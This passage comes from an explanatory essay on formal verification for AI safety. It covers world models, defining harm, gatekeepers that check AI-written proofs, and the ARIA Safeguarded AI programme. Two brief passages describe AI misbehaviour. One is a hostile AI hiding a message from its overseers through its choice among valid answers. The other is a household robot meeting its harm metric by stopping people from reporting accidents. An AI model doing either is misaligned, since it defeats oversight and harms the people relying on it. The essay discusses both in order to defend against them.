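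Supporters of formal checks also cite the safety record of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for modelling but weaker evidence for formal proof, because engineers achieved the reduction mainly with calculations and safety margins.

### Models of the physical world

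Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. NASA engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not cause the Perseverance Mars lander's software to fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so removing every software fault would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

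Dalrymple and colleagues would include the world model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 0.1%, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The value of *ε* has to come from observation because it cannot be proved.

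A model of the environment can also be cautious instead of exact, as Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains. Suppose an AI system controls the inlet of a tank that holds 100 cubic metres. Nobody can predict the inflow precisely, but engineers are confident that it never exceeds 5 cubic metres a minute. A simple backup controller can close the inlet, which takes two minutes. Once a minute, a program checks whether the AI may stay in control. In the worst case, the tank gains 5 cubic metres in the next minute and 10 more while the inlet closes, so the AI may continue only if the tank holds at most 85 cubic metres. The proof that the tank never overflows doesn't require a forecast of the inflow or knowledge of how the AI works.

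If the inflow rose to 7 cubic metres a minute, the proof would no longer apply. From a level of 85, the tank could reach 85 + 7 + 14 = 106 and overflow. A monitor that noticed the excess immediately and began closing the inlet would limit the level to 99. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, wrote that such monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful for the tank because the guarantee depends on an assumption that the monitor can check. But "guarantee" is a misleading word when a heavy storm could make that assumption false.

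People are harder to model than physical systems such as water. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This can work for a self-driving car, which can slow down in case a pedestrian steps into the road. It fails for a chatbot because, if the model allows a reader to do anything after reading any answer, no answer is provably safe, including "hello". Narrowing the set would require a reliable enough theory of how people react to text, which nobody has. Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit and recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains.

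The two sides disagree most sharply about machines that make DNA to order, which someone could use to produce a dangerous virus. The table compares three properties that a machine might have to check.

| Property to check | What it would require | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence cannot harm anyone | Simulating a virus in a human body for years, according to Dickson | Far beyond current science |
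| No protein in the virus can help it enter a human cell | Modelling each viral protein with each protein on the cell's surface, according to Ammann | Still too hard, and would also block some gene therapies |
| The sequence is on an approved list | Comparing the order with a list from a biosafety board, according to Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal | Moves the judgement about harm to the board |

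Dickson is right about the first property. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. But David Manheim objected in a comment on Dickson's post that the proposals concerned narrower questions. Once the board has drawn up the approved list, using it requires no biology, and proving that software compares two sequences correctly is an ordinary verification task. Such a proof would not help if an attacker could bypass the software or alter the hardware.

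Another of Dickson's objections is that the owner of a machine can't easily tell whether it is the machine described in the proof. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also treats the match between the system and the proof as central to the quality of formal evidence. Someone with a copy of a program can compare it with the verified copy, but checking a synthesis machine means physically inspecting it. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet can inspect neither the hardware nor the software.

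### Defining harm

Even a perfect model of the world would not settle what counts as harm. People disagree about borderline cases, and whether advice is harmful can depend on facts the adviser does not know. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful. That would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network, which is itself difficult.

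A measurable substitute for a goal such as avoiding harm is easier to formalise than the goal itself, but it can fail when a capable system pursues it. For example, if a household robot's specification measured harm by the number of reported accidents, the robot could meet the specification by preventing people from reporting accidents. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

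Ammann replies that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can list states that the system must avoid, such as an overflowing tank, and be stricter than necessary. This works where the dangers are few and physical. It also makes the choice of dangers explicit, so outsiders can challenge that choice. But it doesn't help with advice, because the same sentence may be safe for one reader and dangerous for another.

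### Neural networks and their outputs

Both sides largely agree that nobody can prove much about the inner workings of a large neural network. Hatfield-Dodds notes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Treating those parameters as exact real numbers would simplify the proofs, but computers round their results, so the conclusions might not apply to the actual program. Omohundro concedes that methods for proving limits on the behaviour of simpler networks are unlikely to be practical for the networks behind chatbots.

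In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes getting around this by extracting the method a network has learned as ordinary code and proving that code correct. He presents it as a toy example, with a network that had learned to add numbers.

Omohundro prefers to check outputs. The AI must supply a solution and a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before the solution can take effect. This reply is the best supported, because Lean already works this way. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis by checking the statement and the proof, not the model that wrote it.

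A hostile system could still hide a message in its choice among correct answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, choosing one of them can convey 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. The complete specification for sorting a list of numbers allows only one output, but most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, so the specification would often have to be made stricter to leave only one.

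Hatfield-Dodds also argues that someone can turn a system built only to answer questions into one that acts, by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and connecting its answers to a robot. No proof can prevent this, because a gatekeeper doesn't protect against people who choose not to use one, and they may gain an advantage by avoiding the extra work.

### Who reviews the specifications?

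As proofs become easier to produce, people's work shifts to the specifications. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs.

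This weakens one of Dickson's predictions, that AI would give major help with verifying defences against serious AI threats only once it was superintelligent. Cyberattacks are a serious threat, and AI already gives major help with verifying defences against them. However, Dickson had expected AI to get better at proving theorems, and proofs about software do not refute Dickson's view that modelling and specification would remain the main difficulties.

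The objection that review becomes the new bottleneck has some merit. If the 180 million lines had the same ratio of proof to specification as the Signal project, people would have to review 720,000 lines. At the earlier guess of 100 lines an hour, one expert would need more than three and a half years of work. The true figure may be much lower, because a single definition of a memory error can serve every library. Review is easier when many programs share a property in this way, so it is hardest for programs that each have their own purpose.

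A stronger objection is that often nobody has written down what the system should do, so there is no specification to review. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Mike Dodds (2025), states this objection in its title. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* calls it the "elicitation problem" and distinguishes it from the gap between a specification and the world. Ryanair's unclear refund policy was a small example of this problem.

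In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann accepts that trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions. Ammann wants tools that help people express what they want and show them counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such tools can reduce review work, but the audits of Lean statements show that automatic tests still miss errors.

### Which tasks suit formal checking

The table sorts tasks by how well formal checking suits them and shows whether each placement rests on evidence or argument.

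| Task | Suitability | Main gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | High | Unfamiliar definitions | Evidence: major theorems proved, and audits of formal statements |
| Properties of programs | High for precise properties | Missing specifications, hardware and timing | Evidence: the Signal proofs and the 123 libraries |
| Written rules | Moderate | Vague words, exceptions and unstated assumptions | Evidence: experiments on contracts, and one vendor's tests |
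| Physical predictions about engineered systems | Moderate, within stated limits | Conditions outside the model | Some evidence from aircraft and cars, otherwise argument |
| Physical predictions about living things | Low | No sufficiently accurate model | Mostly argument |
| Open-ended advice | Low | Defining harm and predicting reactions | Mostly argument |

Whether engineered systems count for or against relying on formal checks depends on what people expect from a check. Engineers have built models by hand for the controllers of aircraft and self-driving cars, and formal methods help to verify them. But no self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which Ammann cites, learned in a simulation that modelled contact between the ball and rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players,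 but its error had no proven limit.

Open-ended advice ranks low as a candidate for formal checking, mainly because nobody knows how to write the specification. The closest experimental evidence is the test on biomedical questions described earlier, in which checking the reasoning helped very little, though that system was an early one. Formal checks may still suit parts of an answer. If a chatbot recommends a mortgage, software can check the repayments and whether the loan meets the lender's rules, but not whether the user should buy the house.

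### The research programmes in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded Safeguarded AI, a programme on this approach, since mid-2024. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 proposal, launched it to show that AI could deliver economic value under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

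The programme has since dropped its plan to develop specialised AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for the specialised models to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models. Ammann, who later took over from Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

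The programme now puts cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once used dedicated wires and now communicate over the internet. The programme ends in 2027. It relies on AI systems that remain reasonably steerable, which Ammann lists among the open questions.

Others have also moved towards security. The newsletter dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from its name in late 2025, partly because its author sees formal methods as one imperfect layer of protection among several. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) includes the question of how formal methods could set firm limits on AI in critical infrastructure. Companies are expanding too, and Fonseca's *Full-stack verification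 is the new trend* lists recent announcements by Harmonic, SF-Tensor and &Truth, which cover hardware, code for graphics chips and AI-written software.

Secure software makes it harder for a person or an AI system to break into a power station or steal a model, but it does not check the advice or plans a model gives its users. In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. With the Signal proofs and the 123 libraries, that criticism no longer applies to software. Neither project models people or a physical environment, so neither tests the more ambitious part of the 2024 proposal.
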